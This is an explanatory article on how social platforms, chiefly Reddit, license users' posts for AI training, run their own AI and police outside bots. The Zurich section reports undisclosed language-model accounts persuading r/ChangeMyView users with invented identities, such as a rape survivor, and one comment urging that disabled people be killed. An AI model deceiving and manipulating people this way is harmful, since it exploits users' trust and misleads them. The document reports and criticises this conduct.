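# Social platforms that sell posts for AI training, run their own AI and police outside AI

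## The three roles and how a user's post reaches an AI model

Social platforms are websites and apps where people publish posts and read other people's. Examples include X (formerly Twitter), Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Reddit, which consists of thousands of topic forums. Posts are now used to train artificial intelligence, because companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, need enormous amounts of human writing and the platforms hold a great deal of it. Many platforms now also offer their own AI products, and they set the rules on which outside software can read their pages or post to them.

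A platform can hold three roles. As a supplier, it gives AI developers access to its users' posts, usually for money, or passes the posts to its own model builders. As an operator, it offers its users AI features, such as a chatbot or a search tool that writes answers. As a guard, it controls which outside AI can reach its posts and users, for example by blocking automated readers or banning bots.

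Reddit plays all three roles. According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Reddit Is Winning the AI Game* (2025), the company sells access to its posts to Google and OpenAI, runs a search tool, Reddit Answers, on Google's Gemini model, and blocks most automated readers whose owners have no contract with it. In the filing for its 2024 share listing, 404 Media reported, Reddit openly described its users' posts as "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge" for training AI.

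The guard's rules sometimes protect users, which is how platforms usually present them. But a rule that keeps an AI company away from users' posts also protects the platform's income from selling those posts, and it can protect the platform's own chatbot from a competitor. Telling these effects apart requires tracing what happens to a post.

### What the user agrees to

Suppose Lena, an invented user of X, posts that her cheap new hearing aids work better than the expensive pair her clinic sold her.

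Lena owns the copyright in that post, which is the right to decide who may copy it. X does not take it from her. The company tells users in its terms, "What's yours is yours." The clause appears in ConductAtlas' *User Retention of Content Ownership* (2026), part of an independent archive of companies' terms.

By posting, however, Lena gives X a licence, which is permission to use the post without owning it. X's terms of 9 October 2026, which ConductAtlas' *Content License Including AI Training* reproduces, make this licence very broad. It applies worldwide and for "any purpose", expressly including the training of X's own AI models. X can also make the post available to other companies and, because the licence includes a right to sublicense, can without asking Lena give them permission to use it. She receives no money, since the terms treat her use of the service as sufficient payment.

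The licence is non-exclusive, so Lena can still sell the same text to anyone else. In practice nobody will ask to buy it, because an AI developer wants millions of posts in one format from one seller, and only the platform can offer that.

Lena has to do very little to agree to all this. X announced its October terms a month ahead, in its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), and told users that they would accept the terms by continuing to use the service on or after 9 October. Other platforms work in much the same way. *Analysis of Terms of Service on Social Media Platforms* (Kang and McCosker, 2026) assessed the terms of 13 platforms, including X and Reddit, for readability, clarity and the choices they offer. It found difficult prose, a lot of non-committal wording, and little about how long platforms keep data or who they share it with. It found no explicit commitment to let users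 accept one use and refuse another, or to let them withdraw consent later. The study examined only the documents, not what readers understood. It also cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of American adults said they frequently click "agree" without reading a privacy policy, and another 22% said they sometimes do.

### Four routes to a model

Lena's post is now on X's servers. It can reach an AI model through the API, a data licence, scraping or internal use at X.

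An API (application programming interface) is the official channel through which outside software reads from a platform or writes to it. A developer who wants to show Lena's post in another app requests it through X's API, on X's conditions and often for a subscription fee. X's developer agreement (X, 2025) forbids developers to use posts to train "a foundation or frontier model", meaning a large general-purpose model of the kind behind ChatGPT. If Lena deletes her post, they must make all reasonable efforts to remove their copies as soon as possible, and in any case within 24 hours of a written request from X or from Lena, who can only write to the developers she knows about.

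A data licence is a contract between a platform and an AI developer that can allow uses the platform's ordinary API terms forbid. Reddit, for example, has such contracts with Google and OpenAI. The platform and the developer settle the price and conditions without involving the people who wrote the posts.

A company can scrape posts without a contract with the platform. A crawler, a program that opens web pages automatically, visits the site and saves the text. Site owners can list in a file named robots.txt which crawlers may fetch which pages, but the file doesn't block crawlers, so platforms also use technical blocks and go to court. In June 2025, Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic over the alleged scraping of users' comments (O'Brien, 2025, *Reddit sues Anthropic for allegedly sneaking user comments to train Claude AI*).

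In the shortest route, the platform trains its own model on the post. Surfshark (2026), a privacy software company with a commercial interest in the subject, examined ten of the most popular platforms and found that eight train AI on user data by default. Only Discord, a chat service, stated explicitly that it does not.

As guard, the platform mostly sets conditions on its API and fights scrapers. Neither limits what the platform itself does with Lena's post or what it permits under a data licence.

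### Training, retrieval and deletion

Once an AI developer has the post, it can use it in two quite different ways.

In training, the developer runs the post and billions of other texts through a model and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts such text better. Anything Lena's post contributed is spread across the parameters, so there is no entry for it that anyone could look up and erase.

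In retrieval, when somebody asks a chatbot about cheap hearing aids, software searches an index of web pages, finds Lena's post and adds its text to the question. The model then writes an answer using that text, and its parameters don't change.

Developers can use separate crawlers to collect pages for training and for search. OpenAI's GPTBot gathers training material, while its OAI-SearchBot supplies search results in ChatGPT, and a site owner can allow one and refuse the other. A third program, ChatGPT-User, opens pages when a person's question calls for it. OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to these visits because a person started them. The site owner sets all of these controls, so Lena can't set robots.txt rules for her own post.

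Suppose Lena is looking for a job, would rather not tell employers about her hearing, and deletes the post. Deletion can still work for retrieval, but the post has to disappear from X and from every index and temporary store that holds a copy. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of techniques for removing information from AI systems, emphasise that deleting the source record alone does not remove the information, because summaries, indexes and caches can keep or reintroduce it. The task is still manageable, and an outsider can partly check the result by asking the chatbot the same question a few weeks later.

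Training is much harder to undo. Under researchers' strict standard, a removal method is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch without the unwanted text, here Lena's post. The standard compares distributions because training involves some randomness. The obvious way to meet it is to repeat the whole training run without the post, which no developer will do for a single post. Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model to weaken the text's influence. Others only stop the chatbot from repeating the text, while its influence remains in the parameters and may be recoverable.

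Lena cannot settle the matter by questioning the model, either. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model assigns unusually high probability to a text from its training data, from extraction, where a prompt reliably brings that text out. A model can memorise a text that no prompt reliably reproduces, so a failed attempt to extract it does not show that the text is gone from the model.

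A successful attempt can also mislead, especially with short texts. The researchers had an open model, OLMo 2 32B, continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It exactly reproduced 7.54% of the passages from its training data. It also reproduced comparable passages it had never seen, about 24% as often, because the wording was predictable. A sound test therefore compares the post with similar texts from outside the training data. It works best with the exact probabilities the model assigns to each text, which an ordinary chatbot window doesn't display.

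A model trained on Lena's post will not necessarily reproduce it. Models do not memorise everything in their training data, and the wording of a single post may well leave no detectable trace. Lena would more likely object that the developer used her post for a purpose she can no longer refuse.

This limits what a platform can honestly promise. LinkedIn told members that opting out "does not affect training that has already taken place", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), and it was giving the same answer a year later, according to Windows Latest (2025). Reddit's public content policy bars companies that license its data from using deleted posts, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Pixel Envy's blog post *Reddit's Partner Policies, Applicable to 'A.I.' Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* raises the question of whether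 anyone can disentangle a deleted post from a model already trained on it. Such a rule can protect users where it applies to stored copies, retrieval and future training runs. Finding out whether it protects them in practice would require knowing when each licensee copied the data and whether it removed deleted posts before each later run.

Deletion matters even to people who post without their real names. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, interviewed Reddit users about deleted submissions. Most were not very worried about copies surviving elsewhere, as long as others could not easily connect them to their identity or their other activity. For them, a retrieved post that leads back to a named account is probably a bigger danger than training, and deletion can remove that copy. Users who object to the training itself have no comparable remedy.

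### AI influence

Posts also flow from AI systems to users. AI influence covers undisclosed bots, persuasive messages that models write, and assistants that answer in the platform's name.

An undisclosed bot is a software-run account that other users take for a person. A persuasive message written by a model does not have to come from a bot. For example, a marketer can have a chatbot draft a glowing review of a hearing aid and post it from an ordinary account. Users know that an assistant such as Reddit Answers is software, but its answers carry the platform's authority, and the platform chooses what it draws on.

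When a chatbot retrieves posts, it may find a fake conversation that a manufacturer planted about its hearing aids and pass it on as what ordinary people think. Vivek's *Reddit's AI is hunting brands* (2026) reports that Reddit is using language models to detect marketers who do this. Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) estimates that enough fake upvotes to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote would cost about 40 cents. Novaknown, a small news site, based this on a vendor's price of two cents an upvote and left out the cost of the account and the chance of getting caught, so the figure is best read as a rough lower bound.

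### Where the roles conflict

Each pair of roles gives a platform a reason to do one of them badly.

As a supplier, a platform earns money from the access it is supposed to control as a guard. It may block a crawler, citing Lena's privacy, and then admit the same crawler once the crawler's owner signs a data licence.

As an operator of its own AI, a platform competes with some of the companies that it allows or blocks as a guard. X, for instance, forbids developers who use its API from training large models on users' posts, while reserving the right to train its own models on them.

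As a supplier, the platform needs people to keep writing posts, but the AI it runs as an operator can give them less reason to. If the platform's assistant uses Lena's old post to answer the next person with hearing trouble, that person may never write a post of their own.

These conflicts arguably matter less than they appear to, at least where bots are concerned, because a company that sells human conversation loses its product if the conversation stops being human. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a republished Bloomberg story, attributes Reddit's frequent appearance in chatbot answers to its reputation as a place where people give unfiltered opinions. Planted marketing threatens that reputation, so Reddit has its own reason to remove it, apart from any obligation to its users. Advertisers add to that motive because they want to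 reach people, and Novaknown notes that advertising brought in $847 million of Reddit's $895 million revenue in its most recent quarter.

The argument is a good one, but it does not settle how hard a platform will look for bots. Requiring proof of personhood at sign-up would turn away some real users, and according to Novaknown, Reddit asks an account for such proof only when it already suspects a bot. A bot that nobody notices does the platform little harm in the short run. The motive also gives the company much less reason to restrain its own assistant, which it regards as a product to promote.

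## Reddit's sale of posts to Google and OpenAI

Reddit began charging for bulk access to its posts in 2023, before it had signed a large contract with any AI company. Its API had been largely free for outside developers, but in April 2023 the company announced that heavy users would have to pay. Steve Huffman, Reddit's co-founder and chief executive, gave AI as the reason, telling the *New York Times* that Reddit's conversations were valuable and that the company did not need to give that value to some of the world's largest companies for free.

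### The paid API and the moderators' protest

The new price, $0.24 per 1,000 requests from July 2023, first affected independent developers who had built apps on the API. Many people read Reddit through these apps, such as Apollo for the iPhone. Apollo was making about 7 billion requests a month, so its developer, Christian Selig, calculated that he would owe roughly $20 million a year.

Reddit's moderators, the volunteers who run its forums (called subreddits), objected too. Many of them relied on outside apps because Reddit's own app had weaker moderation tools. Blind users relied on some of the same apps. On 12 June 2023 moderators closed thousands of subreddits to the public, most for 48 hours and some for longer. Reddit exempted moderation tools and non-commercial accessibility apps but kept the price for other apps, and it warned moderators who kept their subreddits closed that it could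 replace them. Apollo and several other apps shut down at the end of the month.

The protest did Reddit little visible harm. Reddit told investors in its *Form 10-Q* (2024), the quarterly report for January to March 2024, that its audience had grown in late 2023, possibly in part because people had moved from the apps that closed. Reddit gained from such moves because it could show those readers its own advertisements.

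Huffman's argument about AI companies explains why Reddit ended free bulk access, but not why an app that only displayed posts to readers had to pay the same rate. Reddit could have set one price for training models and another for reading. The company also said it could no longer subsidise commercial apps, which is a reasonable business argument but has little to do with protecting users' posts.

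### The contracts of 2024

As Reddit prepared to sell shares to the public, it disclosed in its share-listing papers that in January 2024 it had signed data licences worth $203.0 million in total, with terms of two to three years. It did not name the buyers. *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, an undated online reference page from mythos.one, gives the wording of the disclosure, and 404 Media reported the same sum.

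Google announced its contract with Reddit on 22 February 2024, the day Reddit published its IPO filing. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, had put the price at about $60 million a year. OpenAI announced its own contract on 16 May. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, later estimated that OpenAI pays about $70 million a year. None of the three companies has confirmed either figure.

Both buyers receive posts through Reddit's Data API, which supplies them in a structured form as they appear. An ordinary crawler has to keep revisiting pages and extract the text from the layout. Licensees also receive Reddit data every quarter, according to mythos.one's account of the listing papers.

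Google said its contract lets it "display, train on, and otherwise use" Reddit content, which covers both training and retrieval. It added that the contract did not change its use of pages its crawler can already reach. OpenAI uses Reddit's API to bring posts into ChatGPT and new products. In return, besides any cash, Reddit can build AI features on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI became an advertising partner.

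Reddit also sells posts to customers other than AI developers. In a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), dated 5 February, the company offered paid real-time streams of "anonymous, public discussion" and listed behavioural analysis and algorithmic trading as possible uses. "Anonymous" here means that Reddit does not require real names. A user's comments can still contain enough detail for a determined reader to identify the writer.

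Reddit published rules for its buyers in May 2024, months after the first contracts began. Its public content policy forbids buyers to use deleted posts, or to use any posts to identify people, target advertisements at them, or spam or harass them. Reddit also promised not to license private messages.

The policy is Reddit's own summary, and the contracts remain secret. Outsiders do not know how quickly a buyer must remove a deleted post, whether Reddit inspects the buyer's systems, what penalty applies, or whether any of the buyer's duties continue after the contract ends. The January 2024 contracts ran for two or three years, and a buyer may keep its copies for much longer.

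### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 14 March 2024, a week before Reddit's shares began trading, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, told the company in a letter that they were conducting a non-public inquiry into how it sold, licensed or shared users' posts with others for AI training. Reddit disclosed the letter in its updated IPO filing. It said it was not surprised by the agency's interest, given how new the technology was, and did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice.

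"Deceptive" and "unfair" have separate legal tests. A practice is deceptive if a company makes a claim, or omits something, that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about a matter important to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A month before the letter, the FTC had warned in public guidance that a company might break the law by quietly changing its terms to use people's data for AI.

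Reddit has a fairly good defence against a claim that it deceived users. Its user agreement had long given it a broad licence over posts, including permission to pass them to other companies, so selling access did not contradict any obvious promise.

It is harder to say whether the sales were unfair under the FTC Act. By the end of 2023 Reddit's archive held more than a billion posts and 16 billion comments, some of them from 2005. Somebody who described an illness there in 2012 could not reasonably have avoided a later sale to AI developers, which nobody was proposing at the time. But the FTC would also have to show substantial injury, and the harm from including one public, pseudonymous comment in a training set of billions is difficult to measure.

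An FTC inquiry is only a request for information, and the agency can end one without announcing it. No complaint or settlement over these sales appears to have become public. The inquiry is therefore neither a clearance of Reddit nor a finding against it.

### How much the sales bring in

Reddit reports its licensing income only as part of "other revenue", which also includes products that it sells directly to users, such as the Reddit Premium subscription. The annual figures below come from Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026), a note in its annual report for 2025, and the percentages are calculated from them.

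| Period | Other revenue | Total revenue | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $15.2 million | $804.0 million | 1.9% |
| 2024 | $114.7 million | $1,300.2 million | 8.8% |
| 2025 | $140.0 million | $2,202.5 million | 6.4% |
| January–September 2026 | $130.0 million | about $2,363 million | 5.5% |

The $130.0 million comes from mythos.one, which attributes it to Reddit's latest quarterly filing, and other reports support it. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*, reports other revenue of $43 million in the second quarter and $48 million in the third. Reddit (2026) announced total first-quarter revenue of $663 million, and Rijo gives advertising revenue as $625 million, which leaves $38 million in other revenue. The three quarters add up to $129 million, and rounding accounts for the difference.

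Licensing made up a smaller share of revenue after 2024 because advertising grew faster. In 2025, other revenue rose by 22% and advertising by 74%.

According to Reddit's filings, at the end of March 2024, before the OpenAI contract, the company expected its long-term contracts, mainly data licences, to bring in about $68 million over the next twelve months. Google's reported $60 million is consistent with that total and would make Google by far the largest buyer at the time.

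The $70 million estimate for OpenAI fits less well. If those early contracts still brought in $68 million in 2025, and everything else in the category stayed near its 2023 level of $15 million, about $57 million was left for OpenAI and every other buyer that signed later. So OpenAI alone probably paid less than $70 million in cash, although the estimate might include advertising or services that Reddit records elsewhere.

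### The renewal dispute

In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Reddit was in early talks with Google and OpenAI about their next contracts. Reddit was exploring prices that would rise as its posts became more important to AI answers. Under a flat fee, a buyer pays the same amount however often its chatbot draws on Reddit.

Pricing by use is difficult because use can change quickly for reasons that Reddit does not control. Semrush, a marketing-software company, found ChatGPT citing Reddit in close to 60% of responses in early August 2025 and in about 10% by mid-September, according to mythos.one. The analyst Kevin Indig attributed the drop to a change in how many results Google's search pages return at once. Reddit's income from a contract that paid per citation might have fallen by five-sixths in six weeks. Citation counts also leave out the influence of posts on a model's training, and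 only the buyer can count how often its software retrieves a post without citing it.

Traffic to Reddit became a second point of disagreement. Websites usually let search engines copy their pages because the engines send them visitors. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, can answer a question without the reader opening Reddit. In autumn 2025, Huffman told investors that AI search was "not a traffic driver today", AdExchanger reported, though he called relations with Reddit's AI partners healthy.

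By July 2026 relations with Google had worsened. *Reddit (RDDT) May Walk Away From Google's (GOOGL) $60 Million-a-Year Deal*, an article on the investor site Insider Monkey, said Reddit might give up the money to stop Google from turning its discussions into answers. The threat was financially plausible, because $60 million is roughly 2% of Reddit's revenue of about $3.09 billion over the four quarters to September 2026. Reddit also earns disproportionately little from the people Google sends, because more than 80% of what it earns from its audience comes from people who log in and use its app, according to Rijo.

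Reddit's shares fell 21% after its second-quarter results, their largest fall up to then. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) attributed the drop to the absence of any new data licence. eMarketer's *Reddit posts 64% ad revenue jump, but Google dispute clouds outlook* instead emphasised Reddit's public quarrel with Google and worries about falling search traffic at the time. The fall alone doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Licensing was only about 5% of revenue, so any disappointment over it probably concerned future growth more than current income.

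On 29 October Reddit reported that search visits had fallen "meaningfully" and were still falling. It warned that if the decline continued, daily users could drop in the fourth quarter by a low double-digit percentage from about 130 million. Its shares fell 29.2% after the report, according to Insider Monkey's *Reddit's Ad Sales Grew 54% as U.S. Daily Users Fell*.

Reddit also said that it would test requiring people to log in to read it. Vargas (2026), in *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google*, says the test is meant to protect user engagement, improve ad targeting and keep AI from scraping posts. Google has said that its use of crawlable pages does not depend on its contract with Reddit, so even if Reddit ended the contract, it would still have to block Google's crawler or put its pages out of reach, which a login requirement could do. People would then be unable to read about an illness,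 for example, without creating an account, and Reddit would learn more about the people who stayed.

The dispute appears unresolved in early December 2026. Reddit has announced neither a renewal nor a cut-off, and in its latest quarterly filing it still treats renewing its content licences as an open decision. According to mythos.one's report on the filing, Reddit was still due $62.4 million under long-term contracts on 30 September, and expected to receive $30.5 million of it in 2027. That is about a quarter of the $118.9 million that Reddit, at the end of 2025, expected from such contracts in 2026. The drop would make sense if the three-year contracts of January 2024 run out in January 2027.

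If Reddit had signed a conventional multi-year renewal with Google or OpenAI before October, the 2027 figure would almost certainly have been much larger. A renewal with a different structure could be missing from the figure, which covers only contracts originally meant to last more than a year. Accounting rules also let companies leave out payments that depend on future use, so the use-based pricing Reddit wanted might not appear there.

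### What users and moderators receive

Reddit does not share its licensing income with the people who write the posts. In its 2024 IPO documents, it instead reserved some shares for eligible users and moderators, along with friends and family of some employees and directors, to buy at the initial price. It also set aside about 1% of its common stock to fund community programmes, and pointed to its Contributor Program, through which users can reward one another with money.

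The share offer let users invest their own money but did not pay them for their posts. The community fund could benefit users collectively, but Reddit chooses the programmes, and people whose comments have trained a model have no particular claim on it.

Even if all of Reddit's other revenue for the first nine months of 2026 came from licences, an equal split among its 130 million daily users would give each only about one dollar. The $203.0 million in early contracts comes to at most 1.2 cents for each post or comment in Reddit's archive as of late 2023. Reddit told investors in 2024 that a small number of people write a large portion of its content, so a payout based on contributions would give them much more than an equal split would.

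Moderators have a stronger case for payment than these averages suggest. They remove spam and abuse and keep discussions on topic, which makes the archive more useful to a buyer. Reddit told investors that volunteers give each community its character, and it listed what moderators do, or fail to do, among the risks to its growth. The usual argument against paying moderators is that they choose the work freely and get a community out of it, but this is harder to accept now that Reddit earns money from selling the result to AI developers.

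Paying users for their comments could also make the comments worth less to buyers, who want candid human conversation. If Reddit paid by the comment, people would have a reason to write more of them or have a chatbot write them. Paying moderators, or funding the tools they asked for in 2023, would carry less of that risk.

### Whether paid contracts protect users

Reddit also defends selling users' posts on the grounds that licences protect those users. When it sued Anthropic in June 2025, its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, argued that licences let the company enforce users' right to delete their posts, protect their privacy and keep buyers from spamming them. Companies that scrape posts without a licence have not agreed to these terms.

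Deletion is the easiest part of the claim to test. Suppose Lena, the invented hearing-aid user, posted on Reddit and then deleted the post. A scraper that copied it a week earlier gets no notice of the deletion and has promised nothing to Reddit or Lena. A licensed buyer has promised Reddit not to use deleted posts, and it can use the API to find out that the post is gone. For stored copies and retrieval, the contract therefore gives Lena some protection that she doesn't have against scrapers.

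The advantage is smaller with Google, which gets Reddit posts through its search crawler as well as through the API. A deletion clause that covers only the API would not apply to the crawler's copies, and nobody outside the two companies knows the clause's wording. The quarterly transfers raise a similar problem, because a buyer may have trained a model on a transfer that includes Lena's post before she deletes it.

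Enforcement is weaker still, because it depends entirely on Reddit. Lena has not signed the contract, cannot read it and probably could not sue under it. If Google kept using deleted posts, Reddit would have to challenge a customer that pays it an estimated $60 million a year and sends it many of its visitors. The two have reportedly argued about money and traffic, but the reports mention no disagreement over deletion. This is only weak evidence that they haven't argued about it, since a breach might stay confidential.

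Payment alone does not protect users' privacy. Reddit could demand the same privacy terms from a company that paid nothing, and it already attaches conditions to the free tier of its API. A paying customer presumably values its access, so Reddit can threaten to withdraw it in a dispute, but the fee also gives Reddit a reason to keep the customer.

An outside researcher could check part of the claim without seeing any contract. They could publish distinctive but harmless posts, wait until chatbots repeat them, delete them, and record how long each chatbot keeps using them. If Google's and OpenAI's licensed products dropped the posts sooner than chatbots from companies without a licence, that would support Lee's argument as it applies to retrieval. The comparison would need many posts, because a chatbot may stop citing one for unrelated reasons. The test would not cover training, which an independent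 auditor could check only with records from both Reddit and its buyers.

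## The University of Zurich experiment and Reddit's rules on AI

The licences that let AI companies take data from Reddit do not cover what AI posts there. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used language models to argue with Reddit users, to find out how persuasive the models are outside a laboratory.

The researchers chose r/ChangeMyView, a forum of about 3.8 million users, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta", a badge with the Greek letter ∆. The forum suits persuasion research because its users record when they change their minds.

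### How the experiment worked

The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their procedure in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Their software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- Generic replies came from models that saw only the post.
- Personalised replies came from models that also received a profile of the poster. Another model had read the person's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
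- Community-matched replies came from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the models wrote 16 drafts, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account that looked like an ordinary user's posted the winning draft, typically about 15 minutes later. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content.

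The accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. That is a success rate of 7.7%. The abstract gives higher rates because it leaves out every post that was later deleted, which reduces the set from 1,061 posts to 478.

| Who replied | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
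|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, community-matched | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

### What the comparison with humans can show

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI reply, so any difference in results between the kinds is probably due to the replies and not the posts. Profiling the posters was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but personalised replies did about as well as generic ones, and the small gap between them could easily be chance.

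The comparison with humans is much weaker, because the researchers did not assign any posts to human persuaders. The human success rate includes every direct reply to a post, even hasty ones, and a popular post can attract many replies competing for the poster's attention. The AI accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts and avoided recent news. The researchers tried to address part of this problem by comparing the AI with individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and the personalised replies beat 99% of them. But those users still chose which posts to answer, which could have raised or lowered their rates.

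The deleted posts also matter because they made up 55% of the total. If the three groups were of similar size, the 478 remaining posts produced about 70 deltas. Counting every deleted post as a failure would cut the AI's overall rate to about 6.6%, still more than twice the human rate but well below the "three to six times" the researchers reported. It is unclear from the abstract whether the human figure also leaves out deleted posts, so the right correction is unknown.

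The researchers also had no control group of posts without an AI reply, so nobody can tell whether the AI changed minds that would otherwise have stayed the same or won deltas that a human would have earned later. A better design would randomly assign each post to get an AI reply, a reply from a motivated human, or neither.

A delta can also mean different things. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of the forum, distinguishes full reversals from modified opinions and from concessions, where the poster admits a reply makes a good point without really changing their mind. The Zurich researchers didn't follow up with posters to see whether any change lasted.

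Some of the AI's success may also have come from lying. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) examined 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. Using a language model to label the comments, they found that 43% claimed an identity or experience in the first person, for example as a lawyer or a survivor of trauma. Their broader figure of 67% is less informative because it also includes comments that merely mention a group, such as "teenagers". The released data don't include each comment's type (generic, personalised or community-matched), so Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether invented experience helped any one method.

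Controlled experiments support the claim that AI can out-argue people in text. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly paired recruited participants with an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters. Its advantage disappeared once the debaters had received extra coaching and the AI was limited to their message length and writing speed. The Zurich comments had a median length of 226 words, so length may have helped them too, although many human comments on r/ChangeMyView are also long.

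Secret persuasion may not work as well in other places. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot. For some of them, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, their views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely opinions vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved other people's views by 0.36. Universal basic income never came up for 40% of those meant to receive the secret arguments.

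Every post on r/ChangeMyView invites argument, so the Zurich results probably overstate how well secret bots could persuade people who are not asking for a debate. But unlike a chatbot that waits for its user to speak, a bot on Reddit can search for suitable threads.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers wrote to the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. The moderators, who told users on 26 April, objected that the forum bans undisclosed AI comments, that nobody had agreed to take part, and that the bots had used false identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one bot that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another that criticised Black Lives Matter "as a Black man".

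Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post* that the moderators would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They do not oppose research in general. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, one moderator pointed to a list of studies the forum had helped with, but objected to researchers manipulating members instead of observing them.

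The researchers defended the study by saying that posters on the forum ask for arguments against their views, and that telling them an AI had written the reply would have made the study unfeasible. They also said that they had reviewed every comment and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment* (Bhaskar, 2025) reports their claim that the potential benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

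The review of comments is the weakest part of this defence. The researchers maintained that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder found a bot arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The Decoder also reported that the researchers falsely told the models that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

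The argument about feasibility is stronger. People who know they are talking to an AI may well respond differently, and so may people who know they are in a study. But researchers can hide who the persuader is without hiding the study. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants gave informed consent first and learned at the end whether a person or an AI had been trying to persuade them. A paid quiz is less realistic than a live forum, but nobody has to read a made-up account of rape from someone they take for a fellow user.

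Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that an ethics committee can waive consent if the risk is low, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. The researchers must then explain themselves to participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, just as a researcher needs a school's permission to study its pupils. She thought the invented trauma would probably have ruled out a low-risk classification, but admitted she might not have foreseen it.

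The university's ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), the committee advised the researchers to justify the method better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not legally binding. The researchers' abstract describes the study as approved by the committee and does not mention the advice.

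After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but it considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later added that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that responsibility therefore lay with the researchers. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports this and quotes Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss research ethics commission, calling the scientific quality "more than dubious" and adding that "bad science is bad ethics". The experiment had no human control group, which partly supports his criticism, because the benefits the researchers claimed depend on the result being sound.

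### The legal threat and the unpublished paper

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He wrote that it broke the forum's rules as well as Reddit's rules and user agreement, and that the company was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands", as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. Reddit did not make the demands public, and no lawsuit appears to have followed.

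The researchers apologised, permanently stopped using their data and decided not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. They also closed public access to their draft, but Retraction Watch had already saved a copy. The university's ethics committee announced that it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

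The decision not to publish did little in practice to protect the people who had argued with the bots, because the experiment was over and its main figures were already in the news. It also meant that nobody outside the team could settle the questions about deleted posts and the human baseline. The moderators' release of the comments has been more useful, since it let Jaidka and Ahmed study the bots' methods without deceiving anyone else.

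Reddit's threat matched its users' interests in this case. Bots that pose as rape survivors harm the people who confide in them and damage the human conversation that Reddit sells. But the rule that most directly covered the bots came from the forum's volunteer moderators, who argued that the bots had also broken Reddit's own rules against misleading impersonation.

### OpenAI's test on the same forum

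OpenAI had already used r/ChangeMyView to measure persuasion, without posting anything there. It collected posts from the forum and had its models write replies in a closed environment. Testers then judged how persuasive the replies were, and OpenAI compared them with human replies to the same posts. Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes the method.

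OpenAI disclosed the test in its safety report on o3-mini, a model it released in early 2025, and used the results in rating the model's persuasion risk "Medium." Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could not release a model still rated above "Medium" after safety measures.

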